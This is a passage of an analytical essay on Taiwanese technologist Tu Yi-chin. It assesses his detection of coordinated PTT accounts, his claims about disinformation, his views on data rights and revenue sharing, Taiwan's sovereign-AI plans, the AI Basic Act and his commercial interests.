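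Tu's best evidence of an effect comes from PTT. He said that during the war in Ukraine, coordinated posts accusing Ukraine of "emotional blackmail" drew in on average five times as many users, enough to crowd other subjects off the gossip board. But provocative posts attract replies whoever writes them, so a fair test would compare these posts with equally provocative ones from ordinary users.

The Thomson Foundation concluded from the 2024 election that false information does not influence public discussion or political decisions in the short term. That seems too sweeping. Lai won despite Beijing's opposition, but nobody knows what the vote would have been without the false information. If ASPI is right to give partial credit to the government's efforts to raise public awareness, a weak effect may partly reflect a good defence.

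Tu's method is best at finding accounts that comment together, so it may also miss falsehoods that spread without crowds of fake accounts. A forged document or planted news story can seem credible because of its apparent source, as when public relations firms plant a story on PTT and then get their media contacts to report it.

### Watching the conversation

Tu's main defence is Infodemic, a system that collects news and social media discussion on a large scale and looks for accounts that act together. In 2022 he said it was very dangerous to let AI judge whether news is true, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *#俄烏資訊戰 AI輔助辨識假訊息 PTT創世神杜奕瑾*. His lab therefore studies how accounts behave. This also helps it detect coordinated accounts that word the same message differently, because they may still join and leave discussions together.

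On PTT the lab measured this with the phi coefficient, a standard measure of how closely two yes-or-no patterns match. For two accounts and a set of discussion threads, it is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

where a is the number of threads in which both accounts post, b and c are the numbers in which only one of them does, and d is the number in which neither does. Suppose there are 1,000 threads and each account posts in 100 of them. By chance they would share about 10, which gives φ = 0. Tu said ordinary users score about 0.02, or 12 shared threads in this example. The two largest suspicious groups, each with nearly 100 accounts, scored 0.35, or about 41 threads.

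He put the chance of such a match at 1.9 in a million and said this was lower than the chance of being struck by lightning, but it is higher than the range he gave for lightning, one in a million to one in 700,000. If his odds apply to a single pair of accounts, about 95 of the roughly 50 million pairs among 10,000 active accounts would match this closely by chance.

Chance still can't explain a group of 100 accounts, but people with the same politics and working hours also turn up in the same threads. Tu found that one group posted from Monday to Thursday between 11am and 8pm, and another only on Wednesdays and Thursdays. These schedules make it more likely that the accounts were hired, but they don't show who hired them.

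He was careful about this in 2022, when he avoided the popular terms for paid trolls, said that agreeing with Beijing doesn't prove someone is paid by Beijing, and pointed out that his lab was not the National Security Bureau. He was less careful at the 2023 forum, where he said the accounts that attacked the head of the World Health Organization were clearly not Taiwanese, because they acted together and followed Chinese politicians and media. He also said that only one in four messages online during Nancy Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan came from a real account. His lab had counted 18,814 posts from 2,581 coordinated accounts. If those posts were the other three quarters, real people wrote only about 6,300 posts about one of the year's biggest news stories, so the ratio must describe a much narrower sample than all online messages.

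#### Dissent and privacy

A system built to find foreign manipulation may also count ordinary anger at the government as manipulation. In January 2024, days before the election, Taiwan's defence ministry sent a phone alert about a Chinese satellite, which the English text wrongly called a missile. Tu said suspicious accounts then flooded Facebook, mainly with criticism of the government's policy towards China (Taipei Times). The ministry had to apologise for the translation, so many genuine users also had reason to complain. In the Taiwan Frontlines interview, Tu used the word "victims" for real users who follow a hostile narrative and grow angry or afraid, but some of them may simply agree with it.

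Taiwan FactCheck Center's *Misinformation in Taiwan* reported that Mei-Chun Lee, an anthropologist at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, has noted criticism of how this security approach treats dissent. The computer scientist Wang Ming-hung (王銘宏), who also studies fake accounts, told Taiwan FactCheck Center that investigators may miss some fake accounts but must never wrong an innocent person. Tu's lab published its list of suspected PTT accounts in November 2021, which lets others check its work but also exposes anyone it listed by mistake.

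The system is also in tension with Tu's own views on data. He objects to companies using people's data for secondary purposes, but Facebook users did not post so that a laboratory could study their politics and moods. He could answer that the posts are public and that he is looking for coordination between accounts. That is a fair defence of finding fake accounts, but a weaker defence of tracking how real people feel.

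Tu's lab has received government money and often studies attacks on the government, so its independence also matters. *Taiwan Counters FIMI*, by IORG, a Taiwanese group that studies information manipulation, urges the state to support independent funding for civil society groups and to avoid controlling or directly coordinating them. Some of the friendliest coverage of Tu comes from 黃兆徽, who hosted the 2022 and 2023 radio interviews and disclosed in the second that she had joined his lab the previous September.

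#### What he would do with the results

In response to concerns about free speech, Tu says he wants to curb bought or artificially amplified voices and leave opinions alone. In *#俄烏資訊戰 「PTT創世神」杜奕瑾談社群「協同性行為」管制措施*, 吳 and 陳 report that he leaves any action to PTT's elected moderators. In the full interview, he accepted paid messages, even from someone hired to praise Russia and attack Ukraine, as long as the payment was disclosed.

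He distrusts censorship by platforms as well. In 2021 his lab launched Project Lutein (葉黃素計畫), which asked Taiwanese users to share posts that Facebook had removed. The lab judged that 98 per cent were neither disinformation nor hate speech, and at the 2023 forum Tu said that 98 per cent should never have been removed. His claim doesn't follow from the lab's finding, because Facebook also removes spam, nudity and scams. The volunteers were probably also people who already felt badly treated. But his complaint that outsiders can't check Facebook's decisions is valid whatever the true figure is.

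More recently he has called for more than exposing fake accounts. He told Taiwan Frontlines that Taiwan should detect manipulation in real time, teach people to recognise its tactics as they would a scam, and ensure that the truth "can be amplified". The first two fit what he said in 2022, but amplifying the truth requires somebody to decide what is true, which he had thought too dangerous to leave to AI. It also makes some voices louder than others.

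He would rather put suspicious accounts through a new identity check than delete them. Each user would show that they are a real person without revealing who they are. If that worked, it would bring PTT closer to one voice per person while letting people keep their nicknames.

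## How does he want Taiwan to govern AI and data?

Tu wants an identity check for forum users, and he also wants the law to give people control over the data that companies and hospitals already hold about them.

### Rights over personal data

Tu's model is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. In the 2023 radio interview that Taiwan FactCheck Center transcribed, he said its real purpose was to return ownership of data to individuals, so that platforms could not forever keep and use whatever they had collected. He singled out the right to be forgotten, which lets users tell a platform to erase its records of them, and the right to download their data and take it to a rival service (data portability). He saw erasure as a protection against secondary use. He valued portability as a check on monopoly, since people who would lose ten years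 of photos by leaving a platform may stay even if they dislike how it treats them.

He complained that Taiwanese media presented the GDPR as the strictest data protection law and a crisis, and called this a prejudice. He can object to that coverage and still accept that the law is strict. It allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, and the rights he admires would be much weaker without the fines.

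He also makes those rights sound broader than they are. The GDPR gives people control over their data but not ownership of it. A company can refuse to erase records that another law requires it to keep, and the right to portability covers only data that people provided under consent or a contract. The GDPR also permits some secondary use, including scientific research with safeguards.

AI makes deletion harder still, because erasing a recording doesn't remove what a model has learned from it. A developer can delete a whole model if it copies one person's voice. But for a large language model trained on billions of pages, the only sure way to remove what it learned from one page is to retrain it without that page, and no company will do that for every request.

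Another gap in Tu's federated system is that it gives control to the hospital, so patients may have no say when their hospital joins a project. Taiwan's Constitutional Court dealt with a similar problem in August 2022, when it ruled that people must have a way to stop the secondary use of their national health insurance records. Tu's wish to return data to the individual is consistent with that ruling, but keeping records inside a hospital doesn't give patients control of them.

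### Paying the people whose work AI uses

Tu also thinks creators should earn money when others profit from their work. His slogan in 2023 was "content has value" (內容有價). He said creators found it increasingly hard to earn a fair return online because others quickly repackaged their work as false news and could earn more from it than an honest news outlet. He wanted legislation to give creators a share of the income, and linked this to campaigns for news payments in Taiwan and the United States.

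Tu's lab has made this kind of promise to volunteers who donated their voices to train its AI singers. "If this model becomes commercial, we will give you the revenue," he told TaiwanPlus in 2025. The lab also has a recording room where visitors can contribute their voice and sign an agreement that lets them sell the use of their voice for shows.

That is more than most people whose work trained large models have received, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money. When a model learns from many voices, nobody can easily say how much each one contributed to a song. An equal split would pay a singer who gave ten minutes as much as one who gave ten hours. A split by recording time would ignore that listeners might want only one of the voices. TaiwanPlus' summary describes the revenue sharing as "federated learning", which is a mistake, because revenue sharing depends on a contract and not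 on how the lab stores the recordings.

One voice actor withdrew from the lab's research and asked it to destroy his data. The radio host suggested that such actors feared for their work, but Tu said the objection was not necessarily about jobs. They felt that AI should not imitate a person so closely. A share of the revenue doesn't help someone who wants the copy to stop existing, so performers need a right to refuse as well as a right to payment. This actor could complain to a lab he had worked with, but an actor whose recordings a company has copied from the internet may not know that the imitation exists.

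### The five parts of sovereignty

By December 2026 Tu was applying the idea of control over data to companies and to Taiwan as a whole. According to La Razón, he told the Spanish-language journalists that the technological sovereignty Taiwan proposes rests on data, computation, infrastructure, governance and models. In practice, these would plausibly mean something like this:

- Data: Taiwanese institutions control their own records.
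- Computation: they have enough processing power to train and run models.
- Infrastructure: data centres, electricity and network connections keep working in a crisis.
- Governance: Taiwan's own laws and regulators decide what AI systems may do.
- Models: Taiwan can train or adapt a model, and can replace a foreign one that it no longer trusts.

His best argument for the scheme is that it also protects companies, because they can replace the model and keep their information when the technology changes. A hospital that keeps its records, test cases and working rules in its own systems can switch to a better language model every year. If it keeps them all in one supplier's service, leaving becomes expensive.

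The digital ministry has its own five-part list, which deputy minister Yang Chia-ling (楊佳玲) gave at a June 2026 forum reported by 互傳媒: computing power, data, talent, marketing and funding. Her list is a plan for helping Taiwanese AI companies grow, including processing power for start-ups and a collection of training texts, while Tu's is closer to a test of whether Taiwan depends on anyone else.

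### What is the federated AI alliance?

Tu also told the journalists that public bodies, backed by President Lai and the economics minister, support creating a federated AI alliance. La Razón, in its subheading, called Taiwan the first country to have one. But in 2023 Tu had already claimed the world's first federated learning alliance, and the Taiwan AI Federated Learning Alliance dates from at least January 2021. The 2026 alliance may be a new body with government participation, or the old one with new support.

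In 2023, Tu described the kind of work such an alliance supports. He said about 120 teams were using federated learning for medical images and genetics, on a platform that reached about 80 per cent of Taiwan's medical centres. In one project, doctors led by Kuo Wan-yuo (郭萬祐) of Taipei Veterans General Hospital helped train a model to find tumours that had spread to the brain. Tu said the model had passed review by Taiwan's regulator and gained the European CE mark.

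The alliance's current membership is harder to establish. Hospitals can use the platform without being members. Tu told the journalists that his organisation had about 2,000 members, which may include people beyond the lab's staff.

The government's commitment is also unclear. Lai and the minister may well like the idea, but the evidence that they back it is Tu's own statement. Yang did not mention a federated alliance in June, and neither did the Cabinet when it set out its position on sovereign AI in September 2026, as 謝 (2026) reported in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*. The government was at least happy to show Tu's work to foreign reporters. Its foreign ministry organised a press programme in Taipei that featured Taiwan AI Labs, which Juárez (2026) previewed in *Taiwán, IA del campo a la sala de redacción*. Tu probably made his remarks there.

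The government has made firmer commitments on computing power. Lai has opened a national cloud computing centre in Tainan that should reach 15 megawatts by 2028, and a second centre nearby should bring the total to 23 megawatts by 2029, according to Taipei Times. This would be useful to universities and start-ups, but OpenAI's partners planned about 1,200 megawatts for a single site in Abilene, Texas. The Tainan supercomputer also runs on chips from the American company Nvidia.

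### Does making the chips give Taiwan control?

In 2025 Tu told TaiwanPlus that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made "more than 90%" of AI chips in Taiwan. In December 2026 he said Taiwan made 100% of the advanced chips used in AI development.

The lower figure is similar to a common estimate. Lee Yuh-jye (李育杰), who started Taiwan's government-funded language model TAIDE, told the news site Domino Theory that TSMC makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Lee's figure covers phone processors as well as AI chips, so it isn't quite the same claim, but Tu's is plausible.

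The higher figure is wrong. In October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC announced that TSMC's Arizona factory was producing Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. China also makes AI chips, as Tu himself told Taiwan Frontlines, though he put them a couple of generations behind. A more defensible claim would be that nearly all leading AI developers depend on one Taiwanese company.

That dependence gives Taiwan bargaining power. Customers can't replace TSMC quickly, and allied governments have an economic reason to care about Taiwan's security. But TSMC makes chips to designs owned by customers such as Nvidia, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American export rules restrict who may buy the chips. Making the chips doesn't let Taiwan decide which models other countries train or what those models output about Taiwan.

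It doesn't even ensure that Taiwan has enough chips for itself. Lee said the government could not afford many, at a time when Nvidia's latest cost about $30,000 each. TAIDE's early versions were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, mainly because his team didn't have enough text it could legally use. The team also built them on Llama models from the American company Meta, so Taiwan's "sovereign" model started with foreign weights.

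Lai has made a similar distinction between selling AI hardware and using AI. CNA, Taiwan's national news agency, reported in July 2026 that Taiwan's economy grew by 8.76 per cent in 2025, driven by the AI boom. Lai said lasting growth would have to come from using AI to build up Taiwan itself.

### Platforms, export controls and talent

Tu told Taiwan Frontlines that he supports EU-style regulation of online platforms. He compared manipulation to carbon dioxide, saying that platforms earn money from fake accounts and fake traffic while everyone else bears the harm, and the government then has to buy more advertising to get accurate information to the public. He said platforms should remove as much manipulation as they can, and the state should tax them if they don't. He also thought Taiwan should learn from the Biden administration's AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles.

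The comparison explains why platforms may do too little on their own, but a carbon tax works because inspectors can measure emissions. Somebody would have to decide which posts count as manipulation before the state could tax them, and the platforms would dispute the figures. Tu's lab builds tools for this kind of measurement, so it could benefit from such a law.

He said American restrictions on chip sales to China help in the short term but are not good for the United States in the long run. Chinese developers can rent computing power abroad to train a language model, but every drone or self-driving vehicle needs a chip on board. He concluded that the controls slow the production of these machines more than the training of models. He is right that renting weakens the controls. But many drones do not need the newest chips, so the Chinese chips he described may be good enough for them.

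To develop talent, Tu wants companies to train managers who can use AI, and students to learn by building models such as TAIDE. Hsu Yung-chen (許永真), who heads Taiwan's AI Center of Excellence, said in June 2026 that the country still had problems to solve in talent, investment and institutions, according to CNA.

### How do his proposals compare with the AI Basic Act?

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect on 14 January 2026. The government must follow seven principles when it promotes AI: sustainable development and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability.

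*Taiwan's AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* (Mok and Chu, 2026) explains how the Act's 20 clauses divide responsibility for AI within the government. A committee under the Cabinet sets strategy, the National Science and Technology Council carries it out, and the digital ministry designs a system for classifying risks. Other agencies help their industries write safety guidelines. The Act also directs the government to make more data available and expand computing power.

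The Act sets no penalties. If existing laws conflict with AI regulation, it gives priority to new technology. It also exempts developers from compensating people for harm from high-risk applications during research and development. Later rules will have to define high-risk systems and their developers' duties. 謝 reported that the government has given itself two years to set up risk management and data governance.

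Tu and the Act use many of the same terms, including privacy, transparency and explainability. The Act's principles are broader than his five tests because they include fairness and safety, but his tests are more concrete. A developer could accept "accountability" in general and still refuse to let an outsider inspect its logs. To satisfy Tu, the later rules would have to require audits, at least for systems such as medical models.

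Tu and the Act differ more over enforcement. Tu wants to tax platforms that profit from manipulation, while the Act relies on guidance and cooperation. Mok and Chu, who otherwise praise the Act, find it weak on digital rights and say it leaves the role of civil society unclear. The Act also does not settle who is responsible for a chatbot like Tay, the question that Tay raised for Tu. Microsoft had released Tay to the public, so an exemption for research would presumably not cover a similar chatbot, and the later rules would have to assign responsibility.

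### Objections to sovereign AI

Alice Yang (楊長蓉), a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, distrusts AI projects that depend on government money. She told Domino Theory that digital sovereignty appeals to most governments, including democratic ones, because it offers control over people. She also said Taiwan's privacy law was "far from adequate", that the government had collected too much personal information during the pandemic, and that sovereign AI could squeeze out small companies.

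Tu can reply that his system gives the state no central database to misuse. That is a real safeguard, but a common data format across most of Taiwan's medical centres also makes it easier to query them all at once. A government that could compel the hospitals to answer could get much the same information without a central database. Federated learning therefore needs legal limits on who may send a query and for what purpose. Ko Ju-chun (葛如鈞), an opposition legislator who supports sovereign AI, wants civil society groups to audit it. Such audits, together with the personal rights that Tu praised in the GDPR, would answer Yang better than an appeal to sovereignty.

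Tai Hao-chun (戴豪君), a professor at Shih Hsin University, doubts that any country needs to supply every layer of AI itself. At an August 2026 forum reported by Newtalk, he recommended "controlled interdependence", in which a country can buy from abroad as long as it keeps the critical controls, has alternatives and makes its own decisions. He called Taiwan a niche participant in the global AI industry and suggested that it develop speech systems and models for particular fields. Another speaker, the law professor Yang Yueh-ping (楊岳平), warned that total self-sufficiency would be risky because one domestic disaster could stop everything. But Taiwan depends on undersea cables, and if all its computing were abroad, a cable break could cut Taiwan off from its AI systems.

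Tu's practical advice is close to Tai's, although his five-part list sounds like a plan for complete independence. He accepts that hospitals and banks will use ChatGPT or Gemini alongside their own models, and his point about replacing the model while keeping the data is an argument for having alternatives.

A shortage of Taiwanese text may be a bigger obstacle. In late 2025 the digital ministry set up a collection of training texts to help models reflect Taiwan's point of view. Only 111 of its 7,161 items, about 1.6 per cent, came from outside government, according to 數位時代's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026). An item may be a page or a whole archive, so the share of words may differ, but a model trained mostly on official documents would have few examples of how people in Taiwan talk, joke or argue.

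Copyright is one reason. Training requires copying the text, and Taiwan's law has no clear exemption for that, unlike the laws of the EU, Japan and Singapore. In 2025 CNA filed a criminal complaint against a doctoral student who had shared a collection of texts that included 140,000 of its articles. They settled, and he took the collection down.

Money is also an issue. In September 2026 the digital minister asked publishers to license their work for free, and few responded. Lee Po-feng (李柏鋒), who chairs the Open Culture Foundation, said everyone would ignore such an offer. His foundation had helped a small project obtain texts by offering a one-off fee, a two-year limit on use and early access to the finished model. Some experts want a legal exemption for training together with collective licensing, as in the music business, where one organisation collects fees and passes them on. The copyright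 scholar Chang Chung-hsin (章忠信) thinks the law can stay as it is and developers should pay.

This supports Tu's view that content has value. He usually argues for paying creators because it is fair, but here payment may also be the only way to get the data. But paying would make a Taiwanese model more expensive, and foreign competitors may have used much of the same text for free.

### His own interests

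Tu has a stake in several of these policies. A biography for a 2025 symposium from PTS lists him as head of Taiwan's federated learning industry alliance, an independent director of Chunghwa Telecom, a board member of the state-backed Taiwan Creative Content Agency, and an adviser to two government programmes on the digital economy. Chunghwa Telecom is involved in plans to bring new optical network technology to the national computing centre. In December 2026 La Razón identified him as the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, but it is not clear which of the other posts he still held.

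The commercial interest is clearer. Yating Intelligence signed an agreement in August 2026 to offer FedGPT together with hardware. CNA's *雅婷智慧與群環簽署MOU 推最懂台灣的標準化地端AI* (2026) calls the company a strategic partner of Taiwan AI Labs. Yating and Tu's lab developed FedGPT jointly, according to 潘's *雅婷智慧推全地端AI平台 「FedGPT」獲2027年台灣精品獎* (2026). Yating's chairman says companies should control their data, models and computing, which is close to Tu's programme. FedGPT won a product award that the economics ministry established, but the award is not a commitment to an alliance.

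The lab is also looking for customers abroad. 李 (2026) reported in *台灣研發主權AI技術架構首度納美國防供應鏈 Taiwan AI Labs宣佈喜訊* that the American contractor DS Federal uses the lab's technology in a platform that US defence agencies may consider buying. The platform's "Awardable" status means it passed an assessment, not that any agency has bought it.

When Tu warns companies that they work for free for ChatGPT, he is also making the case for FedGPT, a product that his lab helped to build. That doesn't make his arguments wrong, and he may well sell the product because he believes in them. He told Taiwan Frontlines that FedGPT is closed source and that customers pay a licence fee. They can keep their data on their own machines, but they would still need permission to inspect how the model was made, even though Tu asks for everybody else's AI to be open to such inspection.
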